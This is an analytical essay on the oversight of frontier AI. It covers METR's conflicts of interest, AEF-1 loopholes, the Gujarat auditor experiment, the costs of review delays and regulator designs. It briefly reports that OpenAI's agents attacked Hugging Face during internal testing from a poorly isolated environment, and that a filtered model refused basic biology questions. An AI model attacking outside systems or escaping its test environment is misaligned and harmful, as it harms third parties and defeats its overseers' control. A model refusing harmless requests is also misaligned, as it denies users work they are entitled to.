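METR has disclosed one of the problems Gyges raises. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would generally be considered to have too great a conflict of interest to audit it.

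Kwak thought ties like these could lead to cultural capture, but they are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told KPBS that anyone with enough expertise to evaluate AI has probably crossed paths with people at the companies. METR could still keep an employee off an evaluation of a close friend's work, and says it has a new policy of weighing the skills it needs against possible bias.

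METR is more independent of AI companies financially than socially. It says it has not accepted money from them and is funded mostly by donations, with a small contract from the European AI Office. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described an earlier, less strict rule that allowed such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of METR's funding.

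AI companies give METR free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. Gyges estimates their value at millions of dollars. METR has acknowledged that the tokens and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

Gyges also traces some of METR's money to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders invested in Anthropic, supported the organisation that METR split off from. Coefficient later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected RAND to pass the money to METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

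*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds similar links across the AI Evaluator Forum's members. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether we would trust an evaluator of BP and Shell if its funding came from a charity set up by oil investors.

Most people wouldn't trust an oil safety inspector funded by oil shareholders, at least without checking its work carefully. But some donors to AI evaluators give because they want to prevent an AI disaster, and they would be wasting their money on an evaluator that hid the danger. These donors may also own shares that would fall if the evaluator found it, so their interests conflict. These financial links show that influence is possible, but not that a donor has ever changed a finding.

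Bak-Coleman quotes a sensible test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment. Many people probably would because of the Coefficient money, even if METR's researchers never thought about it.

Losing access seems a more serious threat to evaluators' independence than any of the donations. METR can replace a donor, but no other company can let it study Anthropic's internal models. Anthropic wouldn't have to threaten the evaluators, since they know it chose them and could choose someone else next time. As in Laffont and Tirole's model, an unspoken hope of future benefit can be enough to keep an overseer silent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told KPBS that companies "have all the bargaining power".

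Removing METR would embarrass Anthropic after such a public promise, which gives METR some protection. The White House Accord doesn't protect METR, because a company could replace it with a friendlier evaluator and still have an outside evaluator.

METR is also small, with about 35 employees according to Gyges, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, so a team of six at Anthropic would occupy more than a fifth of them, not counting the staff needed for its two assessments at OpenAI. A team that size can investigate a particular question well, as the November report suggests, but it can't watch everything a frontier developer does.

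METR lacks a bank regulator's legal power, as Gyges points out. But turning evaluators into public officials would not be enough to make them independent, because examiners at the New York Fed had that power and often deferred to the banks anyway.

### What does AEF-1 leave out?

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's conflict-of-interest rules are full of loopholes.

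| Subject | What AEF-1 covers | Gap that Bak-Coleman identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs (section 2.4(5)) | Staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |
| Control (section 2.2) | Organisational or financial control by the developer under evaluation | Control by a competing developer |
| Personal ties (section 2.4) | A general duty to disclose relevant conflicts | No specific question about, for example, a sister's shares |
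| Future access | No effective rule | Fear of not being invited back |
| Donors | No effective rule | Donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies |

Omitting job offers is the most worrying gap, given how American patent examiners treated their future employers. Scientific journals usually ask about recent competing interests as well as current ones. *PNAS*, for example, considers them relevant if they occurred within the 48 months before a paper's submission.

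Bak-Coleman found cases that AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment did not cover. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR could truthfully answer "No" to the question. Another researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI.

However, Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures. METR therefore told readers more than the specific question required, as the general duty in section 2.4 suggests it should. A less scrupulous evaluator could use the narrowness of that question as an excuse to stay silent. Even with disclosure, readers can't tell whether the job talks affected the assessment. Taking the person involved in the talks off the project would have avoided this problem.

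Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns shares, section 2.4(3) would require Goodfire to disclose them, but section 2.2 would not stop Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. American heart associations have a stricter rule for their medical guidelines. Panel members can discuss a product but not vote on the recommendation if they have ties to a company that makes a competing one.

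According to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator has a reason to impress a developer that might buy it. Goodfire's work at OpenAI also seems closer to consulting than to an audit, since OpenAI's own researchers will be its main readers.

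### Why did OpenAI fire three safety researchers?

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

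The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, but said that talking to METR was their job.

Both sides could be telling the truth. An employee could break a confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator information it needed, and the dispute would then be about whether the rule was reasonable. To judge that, we would need to know what the researchers shared, whether METR was already entitled to it, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rule.

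The dismissals could make evaluations worse even if OpenAI was right. Employees who don't know exactly which conversation got their colleagues dismissed may avoid telling an evaluator anything useful. The three researchers wrote that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

They also feared that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. When OpenAI announced its November agreements, which included lists of approved staff, Korbak called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

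### What happened when factories stopped paying their own auditors?

The best causal evidence on whether companies should choose and pay their own auditors comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the experiment and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

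Gujarat required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose the customer.

The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

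- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians returned to some factories to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when repeated measurements suggested that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met a pollution standard.

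Factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation among factories. The improvement was modest, but it came from changing only how the auditors worked.

This finding is a concern for the Illinois audit law, because developers there will also choose and pay their auditors. The law bans payment tied to the audit's result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract can still guess which result the developer would like.

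METR would gain little from a central pool because it doesn't charge developers. Random assignment would help it more, since a developer could no longer punish a critical evaluator by choosing another one. But the field has only a few dozen organisations, according to Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom. Few of them can do any particular job, so a random draw might send biologists to assess a company's cybersecurity.

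AI evaluations would also be harder to recheck. A second technician in Gujarat could measure smoke from the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Some AI tests are almost as easy to repeat if the developer lets another evaluator use the same version of the model, but broader judgements are harder to check. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled came with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so two honest teams could reach quite different numbers.

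The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. A central fund without random assignment or rechecking might achieve much less. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a central fund that frontier developers would pay into and that an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. Evaluators would then no longer depend on a single company's fees. But if the developers also ran the fund, they could together decide which evaluators got the money, a choice that Gujarat's factories did not have.

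Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could shut a factory down, which probably explains why more honest reports led to less pollution. An embedded evaluator who finds a serious danger at a frontier developer can tell the company and, after any redactions, the public, but it is mostly up to the company whether to change anything.

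## What does delay cost, and who pays for it?

An evaluator with the power to stop a release would need time to run tests, and in the meantime people would have to do without a model that was probably safe. But governments also cause harm by waiting, because a danger that lawmakers take three years to respond to can hurt people during those years.

Slow legislation and slow drug approval have both harmed Americans. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, but didn't pass one until 1938. That law made companies show a new drug was safe before selling it. Since then, slow approval has harmed patients whenever a useful drug reached them late, though it is much harder to identify those patients.

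A drug agency has a reason to be too cautious. If officials approve a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and Congress may demand an explanation. The families of people who die while officials hold back a good drug for a year usually blame the disease. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for another study. Companies that lose sales do complain, however, and a captured agency may give their complaints too much weight.

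### What happened when drug approval became stricter?

In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The law followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. A reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the older law.

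Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how the new requirement affected patients. Companies introduced about 42 drugs with new chemical ingredients a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman compared the money patients saved by no longer buying useless drugs with the value of the effective drugs they never got. He estimated that the losses were much larger than the savings, and that on balance the law hurt patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases would have.

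The cause of the fall is harder to establish. Companies may have already found the drugs that were easiest to discover, and thalidomide might have made them more careful even without a new law. Drug research also became less productive in Britain during the 1960s, but by less, so the American law probably explains only part of the fall in the United States. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) disputed Peltzman's analysis in a comment with the same main title, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*.

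The political scientist David Seidman described the "exceedingly chilly reception" policymakers gave to attempts to weigh protection against overprotection. He thought the balance was hard to assess because it depends partly on values people may not share. Someone who fears another thalidomide more than a missing heart drug could accept all of Peltzman's figures and still support the law.

A 1992 law tried to speed up drug reviews by letting the FDA charge companies for them, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and safety withdrawals are rare enough that a few cases can change the result. If Carpenter is right that rushed reviews are the danger, a deadline for reviewing AI models could cause the same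 problem unless the reviewers had enough staff to meet it.

Faster approval has also worked well. *Peltzman Revisited* examines the 2017 renewal of fees for generic drugs, which reduced the barriers to making them. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Cheaper generics gave companies less reason to invent new drugs, but the estimated benefit to consumers outweighed the lost innovation. Generics are copies of drugs that doctors already understand, so this result is weak evidence about how quickly an agency should approve something new. *Peltzman Revisited* also finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

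### When is a review worth the wait?

A simple test compares the harm a review prevents with the benefits people lose while it takes place. The review is worth its delay when:

p × c × H > B × m

- p is the chance that the model is dangerous.
- c is the chance that the review catches the danger, if there is one, and leads someone to prevent the harm.
- H is the harm avoided.
- B is the benefit lost in each month of delay.
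- m is the number of months.

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. A two-month review would catch the danger half the time, and people lose $1 billion of benefits for each month they wait. The review prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm and costs $2 billion, so it is worth doing. All of these figures are invented, and fairly small changes reverse the answer:

| Case | Expected harm prevented | Benefit lost | Worth the delay? |
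|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2.5bn | $2bn | Yes |
| Review catches only 30% of dangers | $1.5bn | $2bn | No |
| Chance of danger is 0.5% | $1.25bn | $2bn | No |
| Review takes three months | $2.5bn | $3bn | No |
| Harm is $5 trillion | $25bn | $2bn | Yes |

Nobody knows p or H for a frontier model, and estimates of each can differ by a factor of 100 or more. That uncertainty outweighs anything we could learn about the other inputs. Researchers could measure c better by giving reviewers models with planted flaws and counting how many they find. They can also estimate B from what customers do when a model is unavailable. The government chooses m, at least in principle.

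False alarms add another cost. If reviewers hold back 5% of safe models for an extra six months, that costs about $0.3 billion on average, and the review in the example still passes. At 10%, the cost is about $0.6 billion and the review fails.

An agency can also use the test to decide when to stop testing. In the example, a third month of testing would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of catching a danger by at least 20 percentage points, from 50% to 70%. Early tests may well produce a gain that large, but later ones probably find less and less.

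Officials working from the same inputs can require far too much review or far too little, depending on whom they fear. At a catch rate of 50%, the public should accept up to 2.5 months of delay. Officials who feel the full blame for harm but only a tenth of the blame for lost benefits would accept up to 25 months. A captured agency that gave public harm only a tenth of its proper weight would accept up to about a week.

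### Would models queue while China moved ahead?

Sacks warned that an AI regulator would create long queues and "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of regulated industries thrive. San Francisco, for example, inspects its restaurants and has more than 3,000. Kahn also pointed out that some of China's AI rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than U.S. rules.

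The restaurant comparison is a decent answer to the claim that regulation ends competition, but it doesn't say much about waiting. How long companies wait depends on how busy the reviewers are. Suppose one team reviews models, each review takes a month on average, and both the arrival of models and the length of reviews vary randomly. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

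wait = u/(1 − u) months

Here u is the share of the time that the team is busy.

| Share of time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 month |
| 80% | 4 months |
| 90% | 9 months |
| 95% | 19 months |

The wait grows very quickly as the team runs out of spare time. But adding a second team to the office that is busy 90% of the time would cut the average wait from nine months to about eight days. Sacks's queue is therefore a real danger if Congress leaves the agency short of staff, but an agency with spare reviewers could mostly avoid it. Reviewers could be hard to hire, because few people have the skills and developers pay more.

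Amodei fears a similar queue in medicine. In June he wrote that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through regulation, and that AI could "jam or overload" the system by producing many more candidates. He wants drug regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. He also wants a new approval process for AI. The delay test can favour both that and faster drug approval if a typical AI-designed drug threatens far fewer people than a frontier model does.

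A review queue would help China less if it delayed only releases. If every American model waited two months for review while its developer trained the next one, each model would reach the public two months late, but the delays wouldn't add up from one model to the next. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. By that estimate, a two-month review would erase a quarter to half of the lead in products on sale, and a nine-month queue would erase all of it. The lead in research would shrink less, although a developer with lower sales would have less money for the next model.

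A review that can stop only releases also misses some of the danger that arises before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. To prevent something similar, an overseer would have to delay training or testing, which would reduce the lead over China more than delaying releases alone.

### What did the June suspension cost?

Researchers had a rare chance to measure the effects of delay when Anthropic's models were suspended in June 2026. Customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days through no choice of their own, but could still use Anthropic's older model, Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

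Hua measured how often proposed code changes were merged within seven days. The rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 than during the suspension (95% confidence interval -1.4 to 4.3). Fable 5 users proposed 4.8 changes a day before the model's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after its return. Fable 5 had scored about 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on a well-known programming test, so a larger effect would not have been surprising.

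This suggests B, the monthly benefit lost, can be small when a good older model remains available. But Hua's measure could easily miss a benefit. More than 90% of changes already went through within a week, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developers themselves merged 95%. The measure doesn't capture hours saved or better code, and it covers only public programming projects, where Opus 4.8 may have been good enough for most of the work.

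The timing also helped. As Forrester's *Total Recall* points out, Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so most businesses hadn't built anything on it. Withdrawing a model after a year would break products that depend on it. That is a good reason to find problems before release, when a delay mostly deprives people of something they don't yet rely on.

Others may have lost more than the programmers did. Organisations that defend computer networks went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, until the government cleared what Fortune (2026) reported was a small group of "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". If they would have used the model to find serious weaknesses in that time, the suspension made their systems less safe. The British government began assessing how much losing access to American models would hurt Britain's economy and security, according to a Financial Times story that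 Kahn summarises. American companies could therefore lose foreign customers long after the suspension ended.

The repair also inconvenienced users. Anthropic said its new filter would wrongly flag more harmless requests during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that the returned model also refused basic biology questions. A review that ends with a stricter filter may slightly inconvenience every user for months, and the simple test doesn't count that.

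The government's standard for stopping a model matters even more. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow flaw in its safeguards would essentially halt all new releases, because probably no developer can yet prevent such flaws completely. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. But if it is right, a review with that standard would fail every model, and m would have no limit.

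### When waiting may cost lives

Delay does the most harm when a product prevents deaths and injuries. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million miles of their driving through June 2026 and found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that holds elsewhere, a city that keeps the cars out for a year fails to prevent 82 of every 100 injury crashes that human drivers have on the trips Waymo would have taken over.

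Waymo carried out this analysis itself, and a lower injury rate doesn't prove that the death rate is lower by the same proportion. Even so, a regulator who demanded near-perfect driving before allowing any driverless cars would probably let more people get hurt than one who allowed cars that clearly drove better than people.

Frontier models are harder to judge this way. Car crashes are common enough that a few years of driving can show whether Waymo's cars are safer. If a model had a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, we would learn little about that chance from millions of useful conversations. But Waymo could collect its evidence only because regulators let it drive, which raises the question of whether society should learn about a risky technology by using it or by waiting.

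### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster happens, some industries that adopted the technology can't give it up. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The best plan is therefore to start with the industries where misuse would do the least damage and expand as confidence grows.

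In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Half of the industries using the technology can't switch back, and damages range from one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

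Acemoglu and Lensman find, surprisingly, that people should adopt a better technology more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, which seems reasonable for AI. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay matters little compared with a permanent disaster. If the damages are small, faster growth favours faster adoption instead. The dates are illustrative, since the 20% is just double the median risk of existential catastrophe from a survey of AI experts.

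The model's most important assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much the model's conclusions depend on this assumption. If harms appear only through use, people learn nothing about them by waiting.

In another example with invented figures, AI can be used for two periods. It brings a benefit of 1 in each, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful and also does 4 of damage in each. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.3 × 4). But if people learn from that period whether AI is harmful, and can stop if it is, they also have a 70% chance of gaining 1 in the second period. That adds 0.7 on average, for a total gain of 0.5.

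| Policy | People can stop using AI | People cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully now and learn from use | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Wait while a laboratory test reveals the answer | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best if testing can reveal the danger. If the danger appears only in use, adopting AI makes sense only when people can stop using it. Much of the argument about delaying frontier AI therefore depends on how well evaluators can find dangers in advance and whether anyone can undo a release. A company can easily stop a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5 within hours. But nobody can recall published weights or undo a pandemic that a model helped start.

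*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both ways of learning. It recommends an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast a company can scale up a technology, which the regulator raises or keeps low as evidence arrives. In the paper's model, this gives the best worst-case guarantee, even if the company knows more than the regulator or cares less about public harm. That makes it attractive for AI, where the developer usually knows more. But the regulator must be able to measure how far the technology has advanced and enforce the cap, which may be difficult when the research happens inside a company.

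### What would developers do with more time?

The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the tools for a slowdown but did not call for an immediate one. They asked for the government's help because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The tools could be valuable even if nobody ever used them, since it would be too late to start building them in an emergency.

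Running an existing model carries some risk every month, and building a stronger one carries a risk that slowing down doesn't reduce on its own. Gan explains that a slowdown without extra safety research therefore adds months of exposure to current models and leaves the next one just as dangerous.

Gan modelled a developer that has to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe to roughly 1% and delay progress by no more than 12 months. To meet the first limit, its safety research would have to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. That would take about 17 months at the assumed rate of progress if all its computing power went to safety. Development could last 30 months at most, so the developer might have enough time. If safety research were only half as productive, no plan could meet both limits.

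One plan is to work only on safety at first and then resume development at the normal speed. If safety research is only slightly more productive than the minimum, this plan cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a pause of seven and a half months is enough, and customers lose only 4.1%.

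The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's own judgement, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. A government therefore can't use Gan's figures to decide how long a slowdown should be. But the figures suggest that before agreeing to a slowdown, a government should ask what research the developer will do with the extra time.

### The price of acting late

Lawmakers face the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. Early on, a technology is easy to control but nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, the technology may be too widespread to change easily.

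Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic moved from backing only transparency laws to asking for binding rules. He writes that strict rules in 2023 and 2024 could have created pointless paperwork while missing the most serious risks. By June 2026 he worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits starting two years before Illinois's requirement takes effect. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in those two years. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was poorly isolated, or might have checked the company's paperwork and missed the problem. We can't say that the veto caused the attack, but it left Californians without a check that their legislature had voted for.

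Suppose AI causes $1 billion of harm a month. A law passed now would prevent 30% of it, while a better-informed law passed in two years would prevent 60%. Waiting allows $7.2 billion of harm that the early law would have stopped. The later law then prevents an extra $300 million a month, so it takes another two years to make up the difference. If the harm grows quickly, the later law could make up the difference sooner, but people would suffer more while they waited for it. If the harm includes an irreversible catastrophe, the later law may never make up the difference.

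Lawmakers could avoid the choice by passing the early law and replacing it two years later. That would prevent more harm than either law alone, but only if they do replace it. Companies that had paid to comply with the first law, even those that had opposed it, might lobby to keep it.

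## Should government regulate frontier AI more strongly, and through what kind of body?

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), by July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for outside testing of frontier models before release, but they disagreed about who should do it and what should happen to a model that fails. Some members of Congress want much stricter rules, while some investors want almost none.

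### Why regulate frontier AI at all?

Economists often justify regulation by the harm a product does to people who had no part in buying it. If a terrorist used an AI model to design a virus, most of the victims would never have dealt with the model's developer, so they couldn't have taken their business elsewhere or paid the company to be more careful. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if they are badly designed or operated.

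Competition can make this worse, because a developer that delays a release for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes an opposing force, a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. But he doesn't rely on it, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

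Customers also can't punish a company for a danger they don't know about. Airline passengers knew nothing about MCAS, and people who use an AI model don't know what its developer's internal tests found.

These arguments for regulation are strongest for catastrophic risks. If a model writes bad code, the customer will usually notice and can switch to another model, so competition already deals with much of the problem.

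### The case against a central regulator

Dean Ball, who wrote about AI policy before joining the White House science office in 2025, accepts that society may limit catastrophic misuse. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he objects to putting a central government regulator in charge of this because he thinks it would adapt too slowly. For example, several laws and proposals defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Developers then found that they could greatly improve a model with further training, and Ball argues that many of the thresholds would have missed the resulting models.

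*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests regulating large developers as companies, much as governments regulate banks and insurers. Officials could then look at everything a company does, including its use of unreleased models, such as those that attacked Hugging Face. This solves the problem of outdated thresholds, but officials would still have to work out which practices are dangerous. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make such decisions well, a point he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek.

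A power to block releases also leaves room for favouritism. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues support giving the government more information about automated AI research, but want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse. Among other dangers, they mention that such an apparatus could concentrate power in a few companies.

The June suspension of Anthropic's models shows why this fear is reasonable, but it also weakens the case for doing nothing. The Commerce Department blocked two models without any AI law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation under a statute. If officials will improvise whenever a model frightens them, refusing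 to create a regulator doesn't keep politics out of the decision.

Open-weight models are the hardest to regulate. Ball notes that their developers often can't monitor how people use them, and that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, frequently with little computing power. A rule requiring every model to keep its safeguards after release would therefore amount to a ban on publishing weights. In 2025, Ball thought that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change. A regulator could reduce the burden by restricting only models that would be dangerous without safeguards, though it would need good tests to identify them.

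### Five ways to do it

| Design | Who decides | Who pays | What can be blocked | Where capture could enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency modelled on aviation | Government agency, relying on outside evaluators | Developers, a shared fund or the government | New releases and, in extreme cases, models already in use | The choice of evaluator |
| Expert agency with wider powers | Government agency | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | Whatever Congress allows | Appointments, and lobbying by several industries |
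| Self-regulatory organisation | Industry-funded body, perhaps under an agency | Developers | Nothing at first, if participation is voluntary | Developers' control of money and standards |
| Regulatory market | Private regulators with government licences | Developers | Whatever the licence allows | Developers' choice of the most lenient regulator |
| Liability | Judges and juries | Developers and their insurers | Little before harm occurs | Lobbying for legal immunity |

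### An agency modelled on aviation

Amodei's June essay used the Federal Aviation Administration as its example. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with it would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would exempt a start-up that spent $20 million a month, but not a newcomer with no revenue and a $2 billion research budget.

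Each covered developer would have to engage at least one qualified outside evaluator, who would read its unredacted risk report, question the company and publish a review. A government agency could then act against four violations:

- The developer did not complete or publish a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
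- The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use.

Anthropic also lists optional limits on the agency. Congress could forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk, or require it to go to court, with temporary orders for imminent dangers. An agency under the first limit could not have suspended Fable 5 based on Amazon's report alone.

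That limit would reduce favouritism, but developers could then easily weaken oversight by finding a lenient evaluator, without having to influence the agency. If a formally qualified evaluator wrongly concluded that a model was safe, officials who disagreed could do nothing. The FAA has more freedom, since it can refuse to certify an aircraft that the manufacturer's engineers have approved.

Anthropic recognises the danger and calls it "evaluator shopping". It suggests that the government rate evaluators and, at least in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones to developers at random. This resembles the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors became far more honest once factories could no longer choose them. But the framework also makes random assignment optional. The arrangement would be worrying if developers chose their evaluators and the agency couldn't form its own view.

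Rules that require testing also need standards to test against. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar criticism of OpenAI's June plan, saying that it reads like a list of duties but is actually a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites.

### A new agency with wider powers

Ramzanali and Lenhart think rules for a handful of frontier developers may be necessary but will leave most of the problem unsolved. AI models depend on data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, which Congress never properly regulated. They call the result "regulatory debt", by analogy with the shortcuts programmers take and later have to fix. Their proposed agency would require safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, and protect data from surveillance and theft.

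An agency that oversees several industries may be harder for any one of them to capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board dealt mainly with airlines, whereas this agency would hear from AI developers, cloud providers and the smaller companies that buy from them. Its duty to encourage competition would also give officials a reason to object if a testing requirement shut out start-ups.

The breadth has drawbacks, however. A large company could accept a safety rule it disliked in return for leniency on competition, and outsiders might never notice the exchange. Congress would also have to settle long-running arguments about privacy and monopoly in the same law. If AI safety is urgent, it may be wiser to create the testing powers first and add the rest later.

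### A FINRA for AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that frontier developers would at first share models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* adds that the developers would fund the body, which could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

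The idea quickly won support. Fortune (2026) lists the chief executives of Microsoft, Block and Box among its backers, and Altman and Musk praised it too. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

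An industry body could probably start sooner than a government agency and pay enough to hire good testers. But FINRA is a weaker precedent for self-regulation than its name suggests. Ramzanali and Lenhart explain that it enforces securities laws passed by Congress and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees and approves its work. Courts have tied its legitimacy to that supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

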